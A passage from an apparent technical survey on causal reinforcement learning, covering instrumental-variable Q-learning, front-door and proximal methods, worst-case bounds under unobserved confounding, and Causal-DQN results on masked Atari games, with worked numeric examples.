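The paper's formal condition requires the error times the instrument to average zero for every given state and action, which the simulated design does not satisfy. A₁ and A₂ both determine A, so A is a collider. When the total A is known, a high A₁ implies a low A₂ and usually a smaller error. The moment condition is weaker and requires only that the product average zero overall. The simulated design meets this condition, apart from a constant error that shifts the value of every action equally and so leaves the best policy unchanged.

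### How well the algorithm does in simulation

The early version of the paper tests IV-Q-learning on a problem with a known solution. The true reward is SA − A², the error averages 0.8A₂², and the next state is 0.5 + 0.4S + 0.2A plus noise. The discount factor is 0.8. Both algorithms use the six features listed above. The instruments for the three features that involve the action are A₁, SA₁ and A₁², and the other three features serve as their own instruments.

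After a million steps, ordinary Q-learning's policy still fell 5% to 40% short of the best achievable value. IV-Q-learning's shortfall was close to zero, and it made most of its improvement in the first several thousand steps.

The algorithm can be difficult to run. In later simulations, reported in the current version of the paper, the plain updates needed a very large step size and about 400,000 steps to converge. Li and colleagues sped up convergence by multiplying the updates by a matrix they had estimated in advance, and they set the initial Γ with two-stage least squares on 500 random samples.

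The convergence proof also requires a strong instrument. One of its conditions implies that the instruments must explain more than a fraction γ² of the variation in the action that the state doesn't explain, where γ is the discount factor. That is 64% for a discount factor of 0.8 and 90% for the delivery platform's 0.95. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the algorithm converged in the early simulation even though the instrument explains only half of the variation in the action there, because A₁ and A₂ have the same distribution. Still, the proof gives no general guarantee of convergence with the weaker instruments that an analyst is likely to find outside a simulator.

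Li and colleagues offer a second algorithm, IV-AC, for this reason. It is an actor-critic method, in which the actor gradually improves the policy while the critic estimates how good the current policy is. The proof for IV-AC places no such limit on the discount factor, and the algorithm lets the agent improve its behaviour while it collects data. IV-AC has other conditions, including that the critic learns sufficiently faster than the actor.

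### Share repurchases and earnings targets

The current version of the paper applies the approach to real companies' decisions to buy back their own shares. These decisions are sequential because cash a company spends now is not available later. The reward is the value the buyback creates, which researchers can measure only with error. Companies also choose when to buy for reasons outsiders don't see, so comparing companies that bought more with those that bought less could be misleading.

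The instrument comes from earnings targets. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 per share, but it has 100 million shares and is on course to earn $99 million, or $0.99 per share. Buying back one million shares would raise earnings per share to $1.00 (ignoring any interest lost on the cash). A similar company on course for $100 million would meet the forecast anyway, so it doesn't have this reason to buy back shares. If small differences in earnings around the target are close to random, they affect repurchases but are unrelated to the companies' hidden reasons for repurchasing. Heitor Almeida, Vyacheslav Fos and Mathias Kronlund used a threshold of this kind in *The real effects of share repurchases* (2016), which Li and colleagues draw on.

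The data cover 5,666 cases from 1,195 companies between 1996 and 2020. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the companies' actual repurchase policy was 0.015, less than half the optimal 0.034.

Li and colleagues check that the instrument affects repurchases. Their F statistic, which compares the variation that an instrument explains with what chance alone would produce, is 12.19, a little above the usual rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. If this is an ordinary F statistic for a single instrument, then with 5,666 cases the instrument explains about 0.2% of the variation in repurchases that the other variables leave unexplained. The proof for IV-Q-learning would not cover an instrument this weak at any realistic discount factor.

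This check does not test the exclusion restriction. Managers who are about to miss a target can also delay spending or bring forward sales, and either could change the company's value without a repurchase. Narrowly missing a forecast might also lower the share price by itself. The instrument can remove measurement error that comes from the companies' hidden reasons for buying. But if investors systematically misjudge repurchases, buying itself distorts the measured reward, and the earnings target shifts that error along with the action, as the coin toss did on the delivery platform.

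The data also contain fewer than five cases per company on average. The study therefore has to estimate long-run consequences mostly by pooling data across companies, which assumes that similar repurchases have similar effects at all of them. The estimated optimum also can't be checked against a known answer, as it could in the simulations. Testing it would require companies to change their policy and researchers to observe the results.

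### What the method still takes as given

The features must be able to represent the true Q-function. If they omit something important, no choice of weights makes δ average zero for every state and action. The remaining error acts like another reward error and may be related to the instrument. Suppose a delivery platform's revenue levels off at high targets, but the features allow only a straight line. An instrument that moves targets between low values would then give a steeper slope than one that moves them between high values, even if both instruments are valid. Li and colleagues suggest that the actor-critic version may be less sensitive to such omissions, but they leave the proof to future work. Their theory also assumes that the moment condition has only one solution within a range of weights chosen in advance, and they acknowledge that such a range may be hard to find in practice.

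The instrument must also have no influence on the next state except through the current state and action. Li and colleagues call this transition irrelevance. The condition doesn't arise in the airline example because nothing happens after the sale. Suppose a delivery platform used rain as an instrument because rain slows riders down. If rain also led some customers to install the app and keep using it, it would change future demand directly, and the agent would attribute the new customers to its targets.

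Earlier states and actions can satisfy this condition if each period's shocks are independent. They are convenient instruments because the agent already has them, but they weaken quickly with each step back in time. If each state retains 30% of the previous one and actions have no effect on it, today's state has a correlation of 0.3 with yesterday's, 0.09 with the state two days ago and 0.027 with the state three days ago. Adding many weak instruments can bring back some of the bias. Earlier states and actions must also be unrelated to the reward error. On the delivery platform, yesterday's demand would not meet this requirement under A = θS, because it helps to predict today's demand and therefore today's error.

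Above all, the agent must observe a state that makes the process Markov, and no hidden factor may affect both the action and the next state. The transition irrelevance assumption rules out such a factor. If one existed, the action would be a collider between it and the instrument, so conditioning on the action would connect the instrument to the next state. The inventory manager's operating errors would violate the assumption because they affected both the order and the next day's stock. Fu and colleagues use instruments for confounded transitions of this kind, under further assumptions.

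Evaluating a policy in the ten-variable problem requires 11 judgements about hidden causes. A valid instrument of the kind that Li and colleagues use removes the need for only one of them, the judgement about the action and the reward. The analyst still has to make the other ten and must also justify the instrument.

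## What do instruments require, and where do they fail in sequential problems?

Li and colleagues use an instrument to correct errors in the recorded reward. Other methods also use one to recover how actions affect the next state when a hidden factor influences both. These methods require stronger assumptions about the instrument and restrict how the hidden factors can act.

### Three claims about a small graph

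*Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2024) gives an example from newborn care. A mother can deliver at a hospital with a high-level intensive care unit or at one with a more basic unit. Doctors and mothers choose partly on unrecorded signs of risk, so the choice of hospital and the infant's health share a hidden cause. The instrument is the extra travel time to the nearest high-level unit.

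The graph is travel time → hospital → health, with a two-headed arrow between hospital and health. The instrument has to meet three conditions:

- **Relevance.** Travel time affects the choice of hospital, so the first arrow is real and not just allowed.
- **Independence.** No two-headed arrow joins travel time and health. This fails if, for reasons that nobody records, families in poorer health live further from large hospitals.
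- **Exclusion.** No arrow runs from travel time to health without passing through the hospital. This fails if a long journey during labour is itself dangerous.

Independence and exclusion only have to hold among cases with the same recorded state. Data can confirm relevance, and setting the instrument by lottery guarantees independence. But neither the data nor the lottery guarantees exclusion, because a randomly assigned instrument can still affect the outcome other than through the action.

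In the ten-variable problem, an instrument for the reward and the whole next state must meet the last two conditions for 11 outcomes. The analyst must therefore claim that 22 connections are missing, instead of making 11 judgements about hidden causes that the action shares with those outcomes. There are more claims, but they concern a variable the analyst may understand well, and assigning the instrument by lottery settles half of them at once.

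### Why exclusion is harder over time

In a sequential problem, an instrument at one step must not affect any later state or reward except through the action at that step. A study of single births can ignore the effects of travel time after the infant leaves hospital. Liao and colleagues, however, describe about 180,000 records of mothers who had exactly two births in Pennsylvania between 1995 and 2009 and had moved by the second. In these data, the mother's health after the first birth is part of the state before the second. If families near a large hospital also get better follow-up care, travel time has its own arrow to the mother's later health, and the analyst would credit the intensive care unit with the benefit of the follow-up care.

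Some instruments stay the same at every step, such as a doctor's general preference for one treatment. Liao and colleagues note that these can still work if they are independent of the hidden factors at all steps and those factors are independent of one another. The second requirement fails if, for example, some patients are frail throughout and nobody records it. Among patients who are equally ill at their second visit, those whose doctor prefers the stronger treatment will tend to be frailer, because they needed that treatment to reach the same condition. The patient's condition is a collider between the first treatment and frailty, so conditioning on it links the doctor's preference to frailty at the second step.

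A fresh lottery at each step avoids this link. Lasting frailty would still violate the Markov property, though.

### Hidden factors that add to the next state

Liao and colleagues assume that the next state follows

S′ = F(S, A) + e

where F is an unknown function and e is a hidden factor. In the records, the decision maker reacts to e. It follows a bell curve around zero, is independent from one step to the next, and shifts the next state by the same amount whatever the action. The reward is a known function of state and action, which would suit a clinic that scores patients by their recorded test results.

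If the instrument is valid, the true F satisfies

E[S′ − F(S, A) | Z, S] = 0

With the true F, the prediction errors are just e, which averages zero for every value of the instrument Z. With a wrong F, the average error will generally vary with Z.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives this form. The 2021 version of the paper conditions on Z alone, which uses less of the data. Suppose S′ = 0.5S + A + e, where S averages zero and is unrelated to the instrument Z. Grouping the records by Z shows how A affects the next state, but the 0.5 cannot be estimated from the comparison because S averages zero in every group. The 2021 version excludes such cases by assumption. Conditioning on S as well as Z solves the problem.

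The algorithm first estimates F by training two functions against each other, one to predict the next state and the other to find any pattern in the prediction errors that the instrument can explain. It then treats the estimated F as the true environment and works backwards from the last step with Bellman's equation.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines instruments with other auxiliary variables from several datasets, none of which is enough alone. Its method recovers confounded rewards as well as transitions, even if the agent will act in a different environment from those that produced the data. The algorithm for MDPs still assumes Gaussian noise and linear functions of known features.

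### Hidden factors that change what an action does

In the inventory example, the hidden factor changes the effect of placing an order, so it does not simply add to the outcome. When stock is 0, placing an order lowers the average profit by 0.8 on days with an operating error and raises it by 0.8 on days without one. Errors occur on 90% of days, so the average effect is −0.64.

Suppose that on a random half of days, head office sends the manager a memo encouraging an order, and the manager no longer follows the old rule strictly. The table shows two ways the manager might respond when stock is 0.

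| | Days with an error | Days without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days | 90% | 10% |
| Effect of an order on profit | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Orders without the memo | 70% | 10% |
| Orders with the memo, equal response | 90% | 30% |
| Orders with the memo, unequal response | 70% | 30% |

If orders respond to the memo equally on all days, the memo raises orders by 0.2 and changes profit by 0.2 × (−0.64) = −0.128. Dividing the change in profit by the change in orders gives −0.64, which is correct. If orders respond only on the 10% of days without an error, the memo raises orders by 0.02 and profit by 0.016, so the same division gives +0.8. This second estimate has the wrong sign, even though the memo is random and affects profit only through orders in both cases.

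Fu and colleagues rule out the unequal response by assuming that, in a given state, the instrument shifts the probability of each action equally whatever the hidden factor. Their method needs a finite number of actions and the same number of instrument values, each of which encourages one action. With two actions, the value of a policy π satisfies

V(s) = E[w × (R + γV(S′)) | S = s], where w = ± π(A | S) / (Δ × P(Z | S))

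Δ is how much the instrument shifts the action, and the sign is positive if the action matches the one the instrument encouraged. In the equal-response case, the store both orders and makes a profit on 10.8% of days with the memo and 7.2% of days without it, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. The memo adds orders on 20% of days, so the added orders made a profit 3.6/20 = 18% of the time. This matches the true rate for always ordering when stock is 0.

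Fu and colleagues prove another formula that does not need their assumption that hidden factors are memoryless, but it multiplies one weight for every step. In the store, each weight can be as large as 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10, so the product could reach 100,000 after five steps.

*An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) allows the unequal response but assumes that the hidden factor does not change the action's average effect on the reward or next state. The inventory store violates this assumption. An analyst needs only one of these two assumptions, but cannot use either method if they doubt both.

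*Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) treats a simpler case in which the hidden factor affects only the reward. Its error bound is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², so raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 100 times larger, and offsetting that takes 10,000 times as much data. As in Li and colleagues' work, the instrument must be unrelated to the hidden factor once the state and action are known. Few instruments meet this condition, because the action is usually a collider between the instrument and the hidden factor.

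| Method | Goal | Instrument | What the hidden factor may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Find a good policy | Discrete or continuous | Add to the next state |
| Fu and colleagues | Find a good policy | One value per action | Change the effect of actions, but not the response to the instrument |
| Xu and colleagues | Evaluate a given policy | Two values | Change the response to the instrument, but not the effect of actions |
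| Lu, Yang and colleagues | Evaluate a given policy | Discrete | Add to the reward |

### Effects only for those the instrument moves

The estimate of +0.8 is right for the days when the memo changed the order. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. This interpretation assumes monotonicity, meaning that the memo never makes the manager skip an order they would otherwise have placed.

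Travel time can be used as an instrument to estimate the benefit of a high-level neonatal unit for infants whose families would choose one only if it were close. It gives no information about the benefit for infants so ill that doctors would send them there from any distance. This limits its use for reinforcement learning, because a policy sets the action for everyone, including those whose treatment the instrument doesn't affect.

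*The Instrumental Variable Method for Estimating Local Average Treatment Regime Effects* (2016) extends local average treatment effects to sequences of treatments. The group of patients who respond to the instrument at every step can shrink quickly as the sequence gets longer. If a random 30% of patients respond at each step, independently of the other steps, only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, respond at all five steps. If the same patients respond every time, the share stays at 30%, but these patients may be unusual in other ways.

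An analyst who doubts both equal responses and equal effects can still use an instrument to bound the effect. *Estimating and Improving Dynamic Treatment Regimes With a Time-Varying Instrumental Variable* (2021) uses a separate instrument value at each stage to look for ways to improve an existing treatment policy.

### Random bids for advertising space

Xu and colleagues apply their method to a short-video company's campaign to get people to download its apps. The company competes with others for each chance to show a consumer an advertisement. The action is showing the company's advertisement, and the reward is a download. The hidden factor includes rivals' bids and the advertisement the consumer sees if the company's does not appear.

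The instrument is whether the company bids. The company decided this at random each time, which guarantees independence, and bidding greatly raised the chance that its advertisement appeared. Xu and colleagues argue that a bid can affect the consumer only by getting the advertisement shown. This is less certain over time, because in many auctions a losing bid raises the price the winner pays, which could use up a rival's budget and change what the consumer sees later.

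The method weights records with and without a bid so that the advertisement appears as often as it would under the policy of interest. Suppose the advertisement appears 60% of the time with a bid and never without one. To evaluate a policy that shows it 30% of the time, the method gives each kind of record a weight of 0.5. For a policy that shows it 90% of the time, the weights are 1.5 for records with a bid and −0.5 for records without. Bidding achieved only 60% in the data, so the estimate for the 90% policy extrapolates from the consumers whom bidding reached to those it did not.

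Such extrapolation assumes that the hidden factor does not change the advertisement's effect, which is hard to accept here. If the company's advertisement does not appear, the consumer may see one for a competing app or one for shoes, and the benefit of replacing it probably differs between the two. Fu and colleagues' assumption is no easier to defend, because a bid is less likely to win when rivals bid high. Rivals' campaigns also last longer than one auction, so the hidden factor probably carries over from one auction to the next. Xu and colleagues offer extensions for some kinds of such dependence, in which the state includes several past steps or the true state is hidden.

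To protect privacy, the paper does not report results for the real campaign. Instead, it fits a model with six state variables to the data and tests its estimator on artificial records generated from that model. The estimator's bias stayed close to zero, and its error shrank as the number of trajectories grew. Three methods that ignore hidden confounding underestimated the policy's value, and more data did not correct this.

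This is weak evidence that the method would work in the real campaign. Xu and colleagues calculated the "true" value by simulating 100 million trajectories and applying their own instrument formula to them. The comparison can therefore test whether the estimator converges to the formula's result, but not whether the formula is correct for these advertisements. Their estimator again had the smallest error in a separate simulation with known equations and 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps each. In that simulation, the hidden factor is added to the reward and next state, as the method assumes.

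### Weak instruments

An instrument can meet all three conditions and still be nearly useless if it barely changes the action. In the airline example, expensive fuel raised the ticket price by $20 and lowered sales by 40 tickets, or two tickets per dollar. The table compares this with a case in which fuel costs raise the price by only $1.

| Estimated change in sales per dollar | Fuel raises price by $20 | Fuel raises price by $1 |
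|---|---|---|
| No error | −2 | −2 |
| Chance raises the measured change in sales by 10 | −1.5 | +8 |
| Chance lowers the measured change in sales by 10 | −2.5 | −12 |
| Expensive fuel also lowers sales by 2 directly | −2.1 | −4 |

More data would reduce the chance errors in the middle rows but not the error in the last row, which comes from a small violation of exclusion. A weak instrument therefore needs both more data and a stronger case for exclusion.

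In sequential problems, the theoretical data requirement can be large. Liao and colleagues prove a bound on the data required that is proportional to the fourth power of the number of steps and to 1/μ⁴, where μ measures the instrument's strength. With one instrument and one feature, μ is proportional to the square of their correlation, so halving the correlation multiplies the bound by 256. The bound is probably pessimistic. At the best possible rate they cite for estimating a single function of this kind, halving the correlation would require only about four times as much data.

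*Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025) credits a 1997 paper by Douglas Staiger and James Stock with the rule that the F statistic should be at least 10. An instrument that explains 1% of the variation in the action reaches that level with about 1,000 independent records, and one that explains 0.1% needs about 10,000.

Recent simulations show that such checks can mislead in both directions. In *Weak instrumental variables due to ignored nonlinearities in panel data* (2025), F fell from 1,840.5 to 0.9 as the relation between instrument and treatment became less linear, and the spread of the two-stage least squares estimates grew tenfold. Yet a flexible model could predict the treatment better than before, so the instrument was weak only for a method that fits straight lines. *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Data with Instrumental Variables* (2026) found that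 the usual checks for two-stage least squares systematically indicated strong instruments in data simulated with weak ones.

The 2025 simulations also show that a biased method can be more accurate than two-stage least squares. Ordinary regression was biased in every setting, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true effect. But its average squared error was smaller than that of two-stage least squares when the relation was curved enough, including in one setting where F was still at least 10.

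Better estimation can help with weak instruments. *Double Machine Learning for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2025) reports that its method clearly outperformed other nonlinear instrument methods on simulated ticket sales when the instrument had little effect on price. The method still requires an instrument that identifies the effect.

When a method calculates bounds, a weak instrument makes them wide. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) tested this with 12,000 simulated cases. The learned policies improved steadily as the instrument became stronger, and at the highest strengths two methods came close to the best possible policy.

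### Past states as instruments

Li and colleagues' method can use earlier states as instruments. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to imitation learning, where an agent learns a policy by copying an expert's recorded actions. Here the cause of interest is the state, and the outcome is the expert's action.

One of their examples is a pilot who tries to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind. Suppose the pilot always tries to correct half the distance from the intended line, so the intended action is −0.5 times the current position. The next position is the current position plus the recorded action, and each gust adds the same amount to two consecutive recorded actions. A gust that pushes the craft to the right also shifts the next recorded action to the right, so the pilot appears to correct less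 than intended. An agent that learns to copy the recorded actions by ordinary regression corrects only a quarter of the distance.

The previous position can serve as an instrument. It affects the current position, but it comes before the gust that the current position and action share. In the language of the graph, every path from the previous position to that gust contains a collider. But if each gust lasts for three actions, the previous position already reflects a gust that still affects the current action. The analyst must then go one step further back:

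| Estimated correction (true value −0.5) | Gusts affect two actions | Gusts affect three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Previous position as instrument | −0.5 | −0.34 |
| Position two steps back as instrument | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With the longer gusts, the position two steps back is the valid instrument, but it is also the weaker one. Its correlation with the current position is 0.56, compared with 0.84 for the previous position. Swamy and colleagues measured the same weakening in a simulated control problem. They also tested two algorithms in simulations of a lunar lander and two walking robots, with noise that affected two consecutive actions. Both algorithms matched the expert's policy better than direct copying did.

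Time order alone does not supply a valid instrument, so Swamy (2022) is too generous in writing, in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, that "the arrow of time gives us an instrument for free". Time order guarantees that past states come before future gusts, but the analyst must also know how long each gust lasts, and the expert must react only to the current state. If the pilot takes one step to respond, the previous position directly affects the current action, which violates exclusion.

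Reinforcement learning researchers also use instruments in problems without hidden confounders. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) traces this to a 1996 paper by Steven Bradtke and Andrew Barto, who estimated the value of a policy with two-stage least squares. Bellman's equation involves an average over possible next states, but each record contains only one of them. The current state and action can serve as instruments that average out this randomness. Instruments used this way do not correct for bias that arises when the decision maker reacted to something missing from the records.

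### Testing whether a past state is valid

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, let the data decide how far back to go. Their procedure starts with the previous state:

1. Use the candidate state as an instrument to estimate the expert's policy.
2. Subtract the policy's predictions from the recorded actions.
3. Test whether the remainder is independent of the candidate. If the test finds no dependence, accept the candidate. Otherwise, try the state one step further back.

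The first step makes the remainder average zero for every value of the candidate, so the test can detect an invalid candidate only through subtler signs, such as a remainder that varies more for some values than for others. In a linear problem with bell-curve noise, no such signs exist, and Zeng and colleagues prove that every candidate passes, valid or not. If the gusts in the quadcopter example followed a bell curve, the previous position would pass the test even when it gave −0.34.

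The test can work if the noise has another shape or the system is suitably nonlinear. In the three kinds of environment that Swamy and colleagues used, it eventually chose the right state more than 80% of the time for every noise distribution, and about 90% of the time for the two walking robots. With little data, it may stop too early because it accepts the first candidate it fails to reject.

Policies that used the chosen instrument performed better than direct copying and the two earlier algorithms. They also did better in environments with no confounding to bias direct copying, so part of the advantage must come from something other than a valid instrument.

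The proofs also assume that the rest of the graph is correct, including that the expert reacts only to the current state. *Testing the Validity of Instrumental Variable Sets in Causal Additive Models* (2026) studies how to test whole sets of instruments when effects are not constant. When the instrument is a single past state, the analyst still has to know enough about the expert to rule out a delayed reaction to that state.

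## What can be done with neither a full graph nor an instrument?

An analyst with confounded records but no full graph or valid instrument may still be able to use a mediator that carries the action's whole effect, or imperfect measurements of the hidden confounder. If the records include neither, the analyst can still use the records to bound how good or bad each action could be.

### A mediator that carries the whole effect

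Suppose again that half of all patients are frail, nobody records which, and doctors treat 90% of the frail patients and 10% of the robust ones. This time, the drug works only by lowering blood pressure, which the clinic does record. Blood pressure falls in 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones, whether or not they are frail. For 1,000 patients, the recoveries are:

| | Blood pressure fell | Blood pressure did not fall | All |
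|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 180 of 400 (45%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 205 of 500 (41%) |
| Untreated | 85 of 100 (85%) | 260 of 400 (65%) | 345 of 500 (69%) |

The drug appears to lower the recovery rate by 28 percentage points. The front-door formula corrects this by estimating the two links of the chain separately:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ over m of P(m | x) × Σ over x′ of P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

1. No hidden factor connects the drug and blood pressure, so the 80% and 20% are already causal.
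2. The only backdoor path from blood pressure to recovery runs through the treatment. Holding treatment fixed blocks it. Half of all patients are treated, so the recovery rate would be (45% + 85%)/2 = 65% if everyone's blood pressure fell and (25% + 65%)/2 = 45% if nobody's did.
3. With the drug, 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 45% = 61% of patients would recover. Without it, 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 45% = 49% would.

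The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by 12 points, and the analyst never had to measure frailty.

*Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) lists the conditions for using the front-door formula. The mediator must lie on every directed path from action to outcome, no backdoor path between action and mediator may be open, and the action must block every backdoor path between mediator and outcome. The first condition fails if the drug also has a side effect that lowers everyone's chance of recovery by 20 points without changing blood pressure. The true effect is then −8 points, but the formula still gives +12 because it measures only the effect that passes through blood pressure.

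To use the front-door criterion in the ten-variable problem, the analyst would have to rule out, for each of the 11 outcomes, a direct arrow from the action and a hidden cause shared with the mediator. The analyst would also have to rule out a hidden cause shared by the action and the mediator, which brings the total to 23 claims, one more than an instrument requires. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) notes that empirical researchers have rarely used the criterion, probably because its requirements are hard to meet.

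*Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula at every step of a confounded MDP, assuming that the hidden factors do not carry over from one step to the next. The data are a week of ride requests in one city. The action is offering a customer a 20% coupon, and the mediator is the final discount on the ride, which also depends on other promotions. Staff sometimes override the automated policy during storms or concerts, and the data do not record these events.

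Shi and colleagues compared giving coupons to a random half of customers with a targeted policy that gave them to 70% of customers where drivers were plentiful and 30% elsewhere. The front-door method favoured the targeted policy by 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.23. A method that ignored confounding gave −0.96, with an interval from −2.07 to 0.14. They had expected the targeted policy to win, but nobody ran an experiment to check. The result also depends on the other promotions being unrelated to the storms and concerts. If staff cut those promotions too when drivers were scarce, the mediator would be confounded.

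### Two imperfect measurements of the confounder

In the original frailty example, 44% of treated patients recovered, but 60% would recover if doctors treated everyone. Suppose the clinic records two signs of frailty. A grip test, which the doctors never consult, finds a weak grip in 80% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones. A receptionist also notes whether each patient arrives with a walking stick, and 64% of frail patients and 24% of robust ones do. Adjusting for grip as if it were frailty removes only a little of the bias, raising the estimate from 44% to 47%.

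The analyst can do better by using the stick to learn how grip relates to recovery:

| Treated patients | Number | Weak grip | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a stick | 300 | 77.6% | 41.6% |
| Without a stick | 200 | 68.6% | 47.6% |

Between the two rows, the share with a weak grip falls by 9 points and recovery rises by 6. Extending the line through these two points gives about 27% recovery if everyone has a weak grip and 93% if nobody does. Half of all patients have a weak grip, so the estimate for treating everyone is (27% + 93%)/2 = 60%, which is correct.

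The pair of values, 27% and 93%, is a bridge function. They are not the recovery rates of real groups (treated patients with a weak grip recover 41% of the time), but they average out to the right rate at each level of frailty. Among frail patients, 0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 93% = 40%, and among robust patients the same calculation gives 80%. In general, if W is the grip test and Z the stick, the analyst looks for a function h that satisfies

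E[Y − h(W, x) | Z, X = x] = 0

and then averages h(W, x) over all patients.

Unlike an instrument, both proxies must be related to the hidden confounder. They must also meet two independence conditions. The stick must be unrelated to recovery once frailty and treatment are fixed, and grip must be unrelated to both the treatment and the stick once frailty is fixed. The second condition would fail if doctors looked at the grip test when choosing the treatment.

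The proxies must also carry enough information. If frailty had three levels, a two-valued grip test would generally have no bridge function, because two numbers cannot match three recovery rates. If the stick were unrelated to frailty, the two rows of the table would be identical and many lines would fit. The assumption that rules out this second problem, called completeness, concerns the hidden confounder, so the analyst can't check it directly.

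*Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) extends this idea to partially observed MDPs whose records come from someone who could see the hidden state. In one example, a teacher assigns each student's curriculum partly on impressions of personality that no test captures. For a single decision, the graph can supply the proxies. The previous observation serves as the stick and the current observation as the grip test, because both reflect the hidden state. This would fail if the teacher responded to the test score itself as well as to the student's true ability.

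For a sequence of decisions, Bennett and Kallus solve one such problem per step, each time supposing that the new policy made all the earlier decisions. Their estimate averages over the recorded trajectories. An earlier approach required averaging over combinations of trajectories, which would mean a billion terms for 1,000 trajectories and three steps. Bennett and Kallus tested their method in simulations, including one of sepsis treatment. *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns bridge functions for the reward and the next observation, again assuming that they exist. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* shows that proxies can also make a front-door analysis possible when a hidden factor affects the mediator.

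### What the records can rule out

Without a mediator or proxies, an analyst can still calculate bounds. Suppose the reward Y lies between 0 and 1, and consider giving everyone action x. For the people who received x anyway, a share P(x), the records show the average reward. For everyone else, the average could be anything from 0 to 1. Therefore

P(x) E[Y | x] ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ P(x) E[Y | x] + 1 − P(x)

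Bareinboim and colleagues trace these bounds to work by Charles Manski and James Robins around 1990. The bounds hold no matter how strong the confounding is, and tightening them requires more data or assumptions. The upper and lower bounds differ by 1 − P(x), the share of people who did not receive x.

In the clinic from the first section, 20% of patients received treatment 0 and none of them recovered, while 80% received treatment 1 and a quarter of them recovered. The recovery rate is therefore between 0% and 80% under treatment 0, and between 20% and 40% under treatment 1. The true rates, 40% and 20%, lie within these ranges.

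The ranges always overlap, because the lower bound for one action can't exceed the share of people who received it, and the upper bound for any other action is at least that share. One-step bounds can therefore never prove from records alone that one action beats another.

The bounds widen as the number of decisions grows, because fewer records match the whole plan. Suppose doctors choose the plan's treatment 80% of the time at each stage, independently of earlier stages. For a final outcome between 0 and 1, the gap between the bounds is 0.2 for one stage, 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 for five and 0.89 for ten.

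Bareinboim and colleagues give a simulated two-stage example. For patients who almost always received one first-stage treatment, the bounds on the probability of a particular response to it were 0.419 and 0.434. For the alternative, which these patients rarely received, the bounds were 0.007 and 0.992. Even after the common first-stage treatment, the bounds on the final outcome for one of the second-stage treatments were 0.03 and 0.82.

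Analysts can get narrower bounds by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden factors influence each decision, but small errors still compound. If each weight in inverse propensity weighting could be wrong by 10%, the product over 20 steps could be wrong by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues found that even a little confounding at every decision can heavily bias an evaluation. When they assumed that hidden factors affect only one decision, their bounds were narrow enough to choose between policies in simulations of sepsis care and of support for autistic children. Using these bounds requires knowing that the other decisions are unconfounded.

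### Planning for the worst compatible environment

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the lower bound to choose actions. They replace Bellman's equation with

L(s, x) = P(x | s) × (r̃ + γ E[V(S′) | s, x]) + (1 − P(x | s)) × (a + γ min over s′ of V(s′))

Here r̃ is the average recorded reward for action x in state s, a is the lowest possible reward, and V(s) is the highest L(s, x) among the actions in state s. The equation uses the recorded outcomes for the share of cases where the decision maker chose x, and substitutes the lowest reward followed by a move to the worst state for the rest. The result is a lower bound on the true Q-function.

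The guarantee can be much lower than what the agent could achieve. In the original inventory example, the manager's order matches the stock on 10% of days, and the recorded profit averages 0.1 whatever the order. The average daily profit is therefore between 0.01 and 0.91 for always matching, and between 0.09 and 0.19 for never matching. A worst-case planner never matches, which guarantees a discounted total of at least 0.9. Its true total is 1.8, which is better than the manager's 1 but far below the 8.2 from always matching.

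For large problems, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim build this rule into a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values from images. A standard DQN uses each record to update only the Q-value of the action taken. Their version, Causal-DQN, also updates the Q-values of all other actions towards the worst case. It finds the worst state by sampling states and taking the one with the lowest estimated value.

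### Twelve Atari games with part of the screen hidden

The demonstrator in the main experiment was a strong game-playing program that saw the whole screen. The learners saw its actions but only part of the screen. In the table tennis game Pong, they couldn't see the score or the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tended to play the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the data than they were.

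Each learner trained for a million steps, and the scores are averages over five runs:

| Game | Demonstrator | Standard DQN, masked data | Causal-DQN, masked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,412.4 | 281.6 | 980.0 |
| Mean of all 12 games (random play = 0, demonstrator = 1) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

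Causal-DQN beat the standard network in all 12 games and the demonstrator in seven. In Pong, it learned to follow the ball and place it in the corners, a strategy that doesn't require seeing the opponent.

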